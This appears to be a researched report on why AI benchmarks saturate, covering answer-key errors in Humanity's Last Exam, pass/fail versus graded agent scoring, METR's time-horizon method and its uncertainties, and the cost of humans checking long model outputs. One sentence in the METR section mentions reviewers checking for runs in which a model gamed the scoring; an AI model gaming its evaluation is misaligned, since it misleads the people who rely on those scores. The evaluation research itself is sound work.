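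Having experts write the questions seemed to slow saturation somewhat. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age, and a few, including BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the leading models after years of use. But the crowdsourced benchmarks were generally older, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the experts.

### Errors in the answer key

A wrong answer key lowers the ceiling. If the key to a 500-question test has 15 wrong answers, a model that gets everything right scores 97%. More generally, a model's expected score is

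(1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *g*

where *e* is the share of questions with a wrong key, *a* is the model's true accuracy, and *g* is how often it gives the same wrong answer as the key. With *e* at 3%, a model with a true accuracy of 99% scores 96.0% if it never repeats the key's mistakes. A model with a true accuracy of 97% scores 94.1% on the same terms, but 97.1% if it repeats all of them, which puts the worse model ahead. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* warns that flawed questions can promote weaker models and penalize better ones in this way.

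Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. If a model is right half the time and misses about 250 questions, 15 wrong answers in the key account for a small share of its misses, but they might account for most of the best model's misses.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited one of the hardest tests, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 expert-written questions across many academic fields. Outside experts first judged each question, its answer and its reference solution. Several models then each attempted every question eight times to flag disagreements with the answer key, and internal reviewers made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. For those that seemed fixable, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections that kept the question's purpose, and reviewers chose or combined them to produce 1,143 repaired questions. The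 remaining 689 stayed "uncertain" because the reviewers lacked the expertise or evidence to settle them.

Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the verified version of the exam. On questions whose wording or answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. So a substantial part of the models' apparent failure came from errors in the exam.

Some of the faults were in the wording, so the audit doesn't show that 1,143 answers were wrong. The audit also isn't fully independent of the models it helps to score. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and they used models' answers as evidence about the answer key. Experts made the decisions, but a reviewer who sees several models agree on an answer might be more willing to accept it. The 689 uncertain questions are probably the most worrying result. A test meant to be too hard for the best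 models still needs people who can tell whether its answers are right, and the auditors couldn't tell for more than a quarter of this exam.

### When pass or fail discards the difference

Researchers usually respond to saturation by writing harder questions. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that much of the problem lies in the scoring. Most agent tests score a whole run as only a pass or a fail, even though the run may take hours and produce a complete program.

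A single pass or fail carries little information. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software, the top ten agents are within 3.6 points of each other, and none is significantly worse than the leader. Together they solve 91% of the tasks, so some can still do tasks that others can't. But the benchmark can reliably detect only gaps of about 6.3 points, and the largest gap between agents ranked next to each other is 1.4.

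Mistakes in the automated checks are larger than these gaps. For the median agent, stricter checks rejected 17.7% of the repairs that had passed the original checks. Correcting the scores reversed the order of 8 of 18 neighboring pairs. Deleting a similar share of each agent's passes at random did the same, so the order of neighbors on this leaderboard was already mostly noise.

Pass/fail scoring also has a cap, because a run that far exceeds the requirement earns the same as one that barely meets it. Dong and colleagues propose a graded score for tasks with a measurable result:

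score = *G* × min(3, max(0, log(*J* / *J*₀) / log(*J*₁ / *J*₀)))

*G* is 1 if the result is valid and 0 otherwise. *J* is the quantity to maximize, such as how many times faster a program runs. *J*₀ is its value for a baseline, and *J*₁ is its value for a strong human or expert result. The baseline scores 0, the expert result scores 1, and anything better scores more than 1, up to a limit of 3.

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds and an expert can get it down to 25, a fourfold speedup. A model that gets it down to 50 seconds scores log 2 / log 4 = 0.5. A model that matches the expert scores 1, and one that reaches 12.5 seconds scores 1.5. If models only had to match the expert's time to pass, the last two would tie.

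The logarithm gives each halving of the running time the same credit and makes the score independent of the units. It also stops a few tasks with very large numbers from dominating the average. On one benchmark, the top 5% of tasks supplied 79% of the total under a linear score and 11% under the logarithmic one. The limit of 3 prevents huge scores on tasks where the expert barely beat the baseline, since the score there is divided by a tiny logarithm.

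ALE-Bench is a set of 40 programming contests in which answers can be better or worse but never perfect. Its official contest score separates the top ten models into three tiers. When Dong and colleagues rescored the same runs as pass or fail, with the median human contestant as the pass mark, all ten models fell into one tier. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median contestant. The graded score restored the three tiers, though Dong and colleagues consider only two of them robust because there are just 40 tasks. Giving partial credit up to the median contestant's level, but no extra credit above it, still left one tier.

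Raising the pass mark didn't work nearly as well. When a model had to beat the contest winner, the newer top ten split into two tiers, but 89% of the older models scored zero on every task. A pass mark separates only models whose ability is near it, so raising it makes the best models easier to tell apart and the rest harder.

In a smaller experiment on tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, three models had the same number of passes. On one task, all three passed every time, but Claude Opus 5 achieved a median speedup of 10.9-fold, while the other two achieved 1.3-fold, about the same as the reference solution. The original check had measured the result but recorded only whether it met a threshold.

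This is good evidence that pass/fail scoring can hide real differences between models, but weaker evidence about how much it contributes to the saturation of existing benchmarks. ALE-Bench already had a graded score, and it saturated only because Dong and colleagues scored it pass/fail for the experiment. The improvement on AlgoTune, another test of speeding up code, was small. On MLE-bench, a set of data-science competitions where pass/fail still separated the leaders, the graded score produced three tiers instead of four.

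The method also works only on tasks that have a quantity to measure. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks compare a quantity with a threshold, and Dong and colleagues found none in a sample of 30 from SWE-bench Verified. Reports and other work marked against a list of criteria have no natural quantity either. Nor do most reasoning questions, because no answer to a multiple-choice question can be better than the right one. For the contract file, a grader could give partial credit for each planted contradiction a model finds, but a model that finds them all already has the maximum score.

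Requiring consistency is an alternative for questions with one right answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of four related questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96 to 98% right on a single attempt, but between 80.5% and 92.4% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and variants. Much of that wider spread comes from multiplying probabilities. If attempts are independent, a model that is right 96% of the time gets four in a row 85% of the time, and one that is right 98% of the time does so 92% of the time. This amplifies the noise as well as the gap between models. Still, the stricter score is closer to what matters to someone who relies on the model every day.

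### MMLU, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam

One after another, three well-known tests of knowledge and reasoning have stopped distinguishing the best models. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, which experts wrote to be difficult for non-specialists even with a search engine. HLE came later, as models were mastering the other two. The table combines the scores that the tests' designers reported at publication with scores from OpenAI for GPT-4, Akhtar and colleagues for Grok 4, and Google for Gemini 3 Pro.

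| Test | Published | Best score at publication | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% (GPT-3) | 86.4% (GPT-4, March 2023) |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 38.8% (GPT-4) | 87.7% (Grok 4, 2025) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | under 10% | 37.5% (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) |

On September 4, 2026, 34 months after GPQA Diamond was published, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its main index because it "has now been saturated". The current version of the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* also lists the original HLE as a legacy test, less than two years after it appeared, and uses a 1,000-question version called HLE-Diamond instead. The errors in HLE may have contributed to that decision, so its early replacement doesn't necessarily mean that models had mastered it. Three tests are too few to establish a trend,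 but Akhtar and colleagues' figure of 42.9% for benchmarks under two years old suggests that early saturation is common.

MMLU and GPQA Diamond have different weaknesses. MMLU has so many questions that, at a score of 90%, a gap of 0.7 points is enough to tell two models apart, but its answer key contains errors. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an error rate of about 6.7%, concentrated in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics. At that rate, a model that never repeats the key's mistakes could score at most about 93%. GPQA Diamond has a better key but only 198 questions, so an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 7 points. In Akhtar and colleagues' data from late 2025, its top five models scored between 82.9% and 87.7%. Even first and fifth place were statistically tied, although the top score was more than 12 points below 100%.

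Replacing a saturated test with a harder one doesn't remove this problem. Artificial Analysis added GDP.pdf, which has 100 tasks on long professional documents with 4,592 pages in total. GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 28.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 26.2%. These scores are far from the maximum, but the first and third models are only 7 points apart. With 100 tasks, an unpaired comparison could need a gap of up to 13 points to tell them apart, though repeated attempts and pairing would reduce that. The headline score is also all-or-nothing, like CL-bench's, so a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion, and there are about 13 per task.

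### Can rankings survive when scores don't?

Computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most complaints about benchmarks but argues that they have worked anyway. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he points out that a model's score on one dataset is a poor predictor of its score on another, even a similar one, but that models often rank in the same order on both. On this view, the useful result of a benchmark is its ranking of models.

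His evidence comes mainly from image recognition. ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, was the field's main benchmark for most of the 2010s. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* recounts that when Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set in 2019, the models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points but their ranking barely changed. Other researchers built ImageNot, a set of noisy web data meant to resemble ImageNet only in size, and trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch. The ranking was again the same.

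Hardt doesn't think this stability automatically extends to language models. The ImageNet models all learned from the same training data, whereas each language model has its own, so one may do better because it was trained more on similar questions. He suggests training every model on the same task-specific data before testing it. Combining many tasks into one ranking creates another problem, because adding a weak model can change the order of the top models.

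The evidence for language models is less encouraging. *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (2026) compared the rankings of 61 models on 24 benchmarks. The average agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.52 when the models had no common preparation for the tests. Tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks disagree on the order of nearly a quarter of the pairs.

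Hardt's argument is most convincing for models that differ substantially in ability. A flawed question that lowers every model's score by about the same amount leaves a ten-point lead intact, but statistically tied models have little reliable order to begin with. Grouping tied models can be more informative than ranking them individually. Before Dong and colleagues corrected the SWE-bench Verified scores, 23 of the top 30 agents were statistically tied with the leader. Afterwards, only five were in the leading group, although the test still couldn't rank those five.

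## How long a task can a model complete, and where does that measure run out?

Scores on most benchmarks cannot exceed 100%, but tasks can always be made longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, in human working time. It introduced this measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time humans take to complete tasks that the model completes with 50% probability.

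METR's chart of time horizons became very influential. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". But by early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, uses a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person from a few seconds to 30 hours. A typical task might be to write a function or train a classifier, and a program marks the result as pass or fail.

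METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. These professionals have about five years' relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take 2, 4 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or 4 hours. The ordinary average would be 4.7 hours, because it gives more weight to the slowest person. When a task has no usable times, METR relies on an expert's estimate, as it did for 29% of the tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

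Next, METR runs each model several times on every task, using a scaffold that lets it work through many steps. Reviewers check for runs in which the model gamed the scoring. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half regardless of the slope. The software finds the values of *h* and *β* that make the model's record of successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that twenty versions of one problem don't dominate the result.

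The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate:

*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

For an 80% success rate, the term in the first brackets is 1/4. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 12 hours, so its 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. A slope of 1 would give 3 hours. In METR's original paper, 80% horizons were typically about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.86.

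The horizon at 99% reliability is far shorter. The curve for Opus 4.6 puts it at 20 seconds, but the curve isn't trustworthy that far out. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

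A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, but on any one task of that length it usually either succeeds consistently or fails consistently. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes at the time. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, whereas METR's curve would predict about 60% if attempts were independent. Running a model again on the same task therefore helps less than its 50% success rate suggests.

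The steps of a long task also have to depend on one another. METR has in mind work such as debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. It counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. It treats searching a huge text for one sentence the same way, so looking for a known clause in the lawyer's thousand-page file isn't a long task in this sense, even if it takes all day.

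The people doing the tasks are also new to them. METR compares these people to new hires or freelancers, who would need longer than an employee who knows the project. An eight-hour horizon therefore corresponds to less than a day's work for that employee.

### Running out of long tasks

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. If the model passed every task, METR could not estimate this horizon, because a longer one would always fit the results at least as well.

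METR estimates the uncertainty in the horizon by bootstrapping. It draws tasks at random from the existing suite to make a new one, in which some tasks appear more than once and others are missing, and recalculates the horizon. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

Suppose a model fails 3 of the 5 longest tasks. Ignoring task families, if the software draws five times from those five with replacement, about 9% of draws contain at most one failure. The model then looks very good at the longest tasks, and the fitted curve may not reach 50% until well beyond them. If there were 50 such tasks and the model failed 30, a draw would almost never have such a low failure rate. The lower end of the interval is more stable because it depends on the many shorter tasks that the model passes.

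The table shows the growing gap between the estimate and the upper end of its interval. Every row but the last comes from METR's January 2026 release. The last row gives Opus 4.6's horizon after a correction in March, and the upper end of its interval depends on the version of the analysis.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | 2.0 |
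| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | up to 60 h or more | 5 or more |

The interval for Opus 4.5 had been wider still. METR's original estimate, which *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* quotes, had an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR didn't think the upper figure reflected the model's real ability and attributed it to a shortage of long tasks. In January it increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which roughly halved the ratio of the upper end to the estimate. But it had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 tasks.

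The improvement didn't last long. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and that METR needed longer ones. The upper end of Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was at least twice as long as any task in the suite. In May, METR gave the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours", when only five tasks in the suite were that long, and added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

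An estimate of "at least 16 hours" is only a lower bound, so it does little to help a developer argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

### How much the analysis matters

When a model's horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, the estimate also depends heavily on the choice of curve. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, an extra penalty on steep slopes that had made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

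METR then tried a range of other reasonable methods and found that failing an easy task can lengthen a model's estimated horizon. The fitting procedure penalizes a curve by −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the curve gave to the actual outcome. If the curve predicts success with 99.9% probability and the model fails, the penalty is −ln(0.001), or 6.9. If it predicts 50%, the penalty for a failure is only 0.69. One failure on a trivial task therefore counts as much as ten failures on tasks at the model's horizon. Flattening the curve reduces the penalty, but a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

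Failing easy tasks can lengthen a model's 50% time horizon. When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its record. Its 80% horizon rose, as expected, almost doubling to over 2 hours.

Other choices made a similar difference:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
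|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Successes on all tasks under 15 minutes | about 9 h |
| Adjustment for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

METR traced the drop on private tasks almost entirely to a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. The drop could also mean that the model had seen the public tasks in training, but Anthropic said it hadn't trained on these, and METR found no sign that the model had memorized them. Opus 4.6 also did well on similar optimization tasks elsewhere. METR's explanation that a handful of tasks can change a model's time horizon by hours seems right.

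The adjustment for errors in human times is more speculative. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about 3 of a task's "true" length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. Averaging reduces the error. If four people succeed at a task, the geometric mean of their times should be within a factor of about 1.65 of the true length in 80% of cases. But the tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many whose times are too high, since overestimating a task's time moves it up the list. These overestimates inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

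Nobody can remove the existing errors, so METR added more, measured how much the added errors raised the horizon, and extrapolated back to a suite without any errors. It suggests a reduction of about 30% in the best models' 50% horizons, but can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

METR responds to concerns about its modelling choices by saying that most reasonable alternatives give results within its published intervals. It considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. This is a fair defense of the intervals, but few people who share the chart give them much attention. Most of the alternatives also lower the 50% horizon, so the published estimates seem more likely to overstate the latest models' horizons than to understate them.

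### Is the trend more reliable than the horizons?

METR's original paper found that horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. That doubling time wouldn't change if every human time were wrong by the same factor, because every model's horizon would be wrong by that factor too.

In November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28 to 47%, because a task that defeats some skilled people is harder than the successful times suggest.

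Errors that grow with the length of the task are more of a problem. If METR had the right time for an 8-minute task but recorded an 8-hour task as 16 hours, a model's progress from one to the other would look like 6.9 doublings instead of 5.9, so the true doubling time would be 17% longer than the measured one. ErnestScribbler suspects a related bias, that more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, but couldn't test it without more data from METR.

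These checks kept METR's tasks the same, but changing the tasks has a larger effect. When METR moved to the 228-task suite, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new suite lowered the estimates for two old versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. Growth is exponential on both suites, but its speed is uncertain by more than 10%.

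Nguyen and Fithian, who are statisticians at Berkeley, question whether equal steps on the chart mean equal progress. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. They replaced this assumption with a flexible function *f*, a spline, which they estimated from the data:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × *f*(log₂ *t*)

*α* is the model's ability, and *f* converts a task's human time into its difficulty for models. Under METR's assumption, *f* is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian found that it was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in METR's suite was hardly more difficult for a model than a 2-minute one.

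On the flat stretch, a tiny gain in ability greatly lengthens a model's horizon. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The new method also predicted results on unseen task families better than the standard approach on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so it is little evidence of whether the figures for today's models are right.

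Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. Their plot of the models' abilities, *α*, on a suitable scale almost matched METR's original chart, and matched it more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of models' ability on its tasks, even where it is a poor guide to how long humans take on the tasks that models can complete.

The flat stretch also matters for future versions of the chart. Difficulty need not keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than 30 hours. If a new set of week-long tasks turned out to be about as hard for models as day-long ones, horizons could jump from a day to a week with little real improvement in the models.

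### METR's November 2026 update

In November 2026, METR extended its suite with tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and with open-ended tasks relevant to automating AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information in reporting that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

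If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original 7-month rate. The two new results are consistent with METR's earlier ones. A 12-hour horizon in February 2026, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. But 3.6 months isn't clear evidence that growth has recently sped up or slowed down. With the previous suite, METR calculated a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023 and 89 days (2.9 months) for those since 2024.

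The working-week figure is less certain than the 12-hour figure was, because most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. If these are as accurate as METR's earlier estimates, a task listed at 40 hours could easily take anywhere from 10 to 160. Random errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but a general tendency to overestimate long jobs would not. METR could check its earlier estimates only on tasks that people had also completed, so there is less evidence about how accurate its estimates are for week-long work.

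Even so, the update provides strong evidence of progress. The previous suite could show only that the best models had horizons above 16 hours. A model that completes tasks several times longer clearly has a horizon well above 16 hours, even if the estimate is off by a factor of two.

### Tidy tasks and judgment

Another criticism is that METR's tasks are too tidy to represent real work. They come with clear instructions, everything needed to complete them, and a program to score the result. A real job often involves finding out what the client wants, working with other people, and producing something that no program can score.

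METR largely agrees. Its original paper found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, and its later work found that they performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It found that horizons in other fields followed similar exponential trends but at different levels, so it doesn't claim that an eight-hour horizon in software means eight hours in law or management.

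Human time may not be a useful scale in some fields, because a time horizon means little unless models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's own work on video understanding, where the time people needed for a task had little to do with whether models succeeded. Mertens and colleagues later found only a weak relationship between the two across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

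Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons extrapolated from METR's results are far longer than those on internal tasks at OpenAI and Google.

The open-ended tasks in the November update partly address these criticisms. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

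METR's own description of the best evaluation designs as "borderline-useful" sounds more favorable. Newsroom America also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The accounts are compatible if a "borderline" design is close to being worth using and a "useful" one is good enough for a researcher to adopt. Models could then improve a great deal in a year without producing a design METR wanted to run. "Borderline above the bar" is harder to reconcile with Faisal's summary that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. The safest reading is that the best models are near the threshold and that METR has no clear example of one passing it.

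Designing evaluations requires some of the skills this field is short of, such as noticing that a test measures the wrong thing. Even one good design would be valuable, so a low average rating could hide an important advance. But METR's own staff judged these designs, and they know what they need and may have particular tastes. Researchers elsewhere might have found some of the designs useful.

Neither task gives a time horizon. A designer might spend a week on an evaluation and produce something useless, so the time spent is a poor guide to what counts as success. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects that trends will remain difficult to establish on tasks that are hard to verify. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

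### The cost of longer tasks

METR could reduce its reliance on estimates by paying more people to do long tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* works out what this would cost for 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people timed on every task:

50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours

That is about 80 working weeks of specialist labor, and the post estimates that it could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including task design. By comparison, GPQA's total cost of about a hundred thousand dollars seemed shocking to many academics in 2024.

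The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that every attempt succeeds. METR uses only times from successful attempts, and people often give up on long tasks or get them wrong. If half of all attempts failed after using the full 32 hours, collecting two successful attempts per task would take about 6,400 hours.

The human work required also rises with the horizon. If horizons grow tenfold in a year, a suite with the same number of tasks at the new horizon needs ten times as many hours, so the 3,200 hours become 32,000, or about 16 years of full-time work for one person. Hiring more people would spread the work out, but a person timed on a two-month task still needs two months to finish it. At that rate of growth, which doubles horizons every 3.6 months, they would grow by nearly half in those two months.

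Using estimated times avoids most of this expense, and automatic marking makes long programming tasks fairly cheap to score. But new tests still don't stay useful for long. Models had already saturated part of MirrorCode, a benchmark of long programming tasks, before its designers finished building it.

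## What does it cost people to check a model's work?

An adult reading English silently at a typical speed of 238 words a minute would need about 52 hours to read a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. A model can process the same input in minutes. In the experiments with recursive language models, the estimated price of having GPT-5-mini read the full input was about 25 cents per million tokens. A human reader paid $18 to $30 an hour, roughly the rate in one of the studies below, would cost between $950 and $1,600. Stronger models cost more than GPT-5-mini, but even at twenty times its price, a million tokens of input would cost $5.

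Models can also write far more than anyone can read. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Hong (홍, 2026) reports in *AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협* that the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and used about 130 billion tokens. One person reading for 2,000 hours a year would need about 3,400 years to read that many tokens. Nobody has to read them all, because mistakes made along the way don't matter if the final proof is correct.

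### Cheap and expensive checks

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand means trying prime numbers in order until the 23rd, 83, divides it evenly. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. For numbers with hundreds of digits, finding the factors can take an enormous amount of computing, while the check still takes a fraction of a second.

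Some long-context tasks take very little time to check, and others take a great deal. The lawyer's thousand-page file has about 500,000 words and takes 35 hours to read. The times in this table are rough estimates for a lawyer who hasn't read the file.

| The model's answer | What the lawyer must do to check it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of a clause, with a page number | Look at the page | A minute |
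| Two clauses that contradict each other | Read both, and any definitions they rely on | A few minutes |
| A one-page summary | Find support for each statement, then look for anything important that is missing | Hours for the statements, 35 hours for the omissions |
| "The file contains no contradictions" | Read everything and compare the clauses | 35 hours or more |
| "The supplier has a weak case" | Read the relevant parts and form an independent opinion | Hours or days, and another lawyer may disagree |

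Quoting two clauses can be enough to prove that the file contains a contradiction, but a proof that it contains none would have to be longer. Computer scientists study a formal version of this asymmetry. The class NP consists of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly. Nobody knows whether every "no" answer also has such a proof, but most researchers suspect that some don't.

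### Why omissions are the hardest errors to catch

Omissions are harder to check than false statements because the answer contains nothing to look up. Spot checks of the source don't help much. Suppose the model misses the conflict between the Effective Date on page 3, the delivery deadline on page 40 and the delivery ban on page 900. A lawyer who reads a random half of the pages has a 50% chance of seeing any one passage, but only a 12.5% chance (0.5³) of seeing all three. Reading 90% of the pages raises the chance of seeing all three to only 73%.

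A second, independent search lets people estimate how many errors both searches missed. Suppose a model finds 12 contradictions, a lawyer finds 8, and 6 are on both lists. The lawyer has found half of the model's 12, so the lawyer's 8 are probably about half of all the contradictions, for a total of about 16. The two lists together contain 14, so about 2 remain unfound. This assumes that the lawyer is equally likely to find every contradiction. In practice, some are hard for both the lawyer and the model to find, so the estimate tends to be too low. The method also requires the lawyer to do the search that the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

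In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) measured the cost of checking book summaries when the checker has already read the book. They hired 14 people who had read recent books for pleasure, and bought copies of 26 of those books. Five models summarized each book, and GPT-4 split the summaries into single claims. The readers marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, quoting evidence where they could. Each book took about 11 hours to check, and the reader earned $200 for it. Checking all 3,158 claims cost $5,200.

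Checking took about five and a half minutes per claim. An average summary had about 460 words, which take two minutes to read but took more than two hours to check. One reader could tell immediately whether an abstract claim was true but had trouble finding a passage that proved it. Another said that the only accurate citation for some claims would be the whole book.

Checking the claims could not reveal what the summaries had left out, because every claim came from a summary. The readers reported omissions in separate comments, which showed that all the models frequently left out key events, details and themes. Claude 3 Opus did best on faithfulness, with 91% of its claims marked faithful, but a summary of a crime novel that omitted the murder could still score 100% on that measure.

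### Making answer keys for long inputs

The designer of a long-context benchmark has to do the same work as the lawyer, and needs an answer key with fewer mistakes than the models make. Planting the answers, as in needle tests and altered contracts, takes the least work. One weakness is that the model may detect the alteration. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from novels in which another benchmark had changed the names, and it identified the originals and pointed out the changes.

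The NoCha benchmark relies on people who have already read the books. Twenty-three readers wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 novels, nearly all from 2023 or 2024. Each pair has one true claim and one false claim about the same event or character. A model gets the whole book and one claim at a time, and it earns credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly, so guessing would score 25%. The best model at the time, GPT-4o, scored 55.8%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 40.2%, although an earlier version of it had scored perfectly on a standard needle-in-a-haystack test at 128,000 tokens. Other annotators judged how much of the book was needed to verify a sample of the pairs. One or two sentences were enough for 12%, and 48% required reasoning over the whole book.

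The human work on NoCha cost $3,330. Running the six commercial models cost about $8,000, or roughly a dollar per claim, because a model had to process the whole book again for each claim while the readers could rely on memory. The $3,330 doesn't include time spent reading the books. At 238 words a minute, reading all 67 books once takes about 460 hours, which would have cost $8,000 to $14,000 at the $18 to $30 an hour that the hired readers earned. This method works only for texts that people already read for pleasure, which excludes documents such as supply contracts. The books also have to be new, because models may have been trained on older ones, so the designers need to keep adding more.

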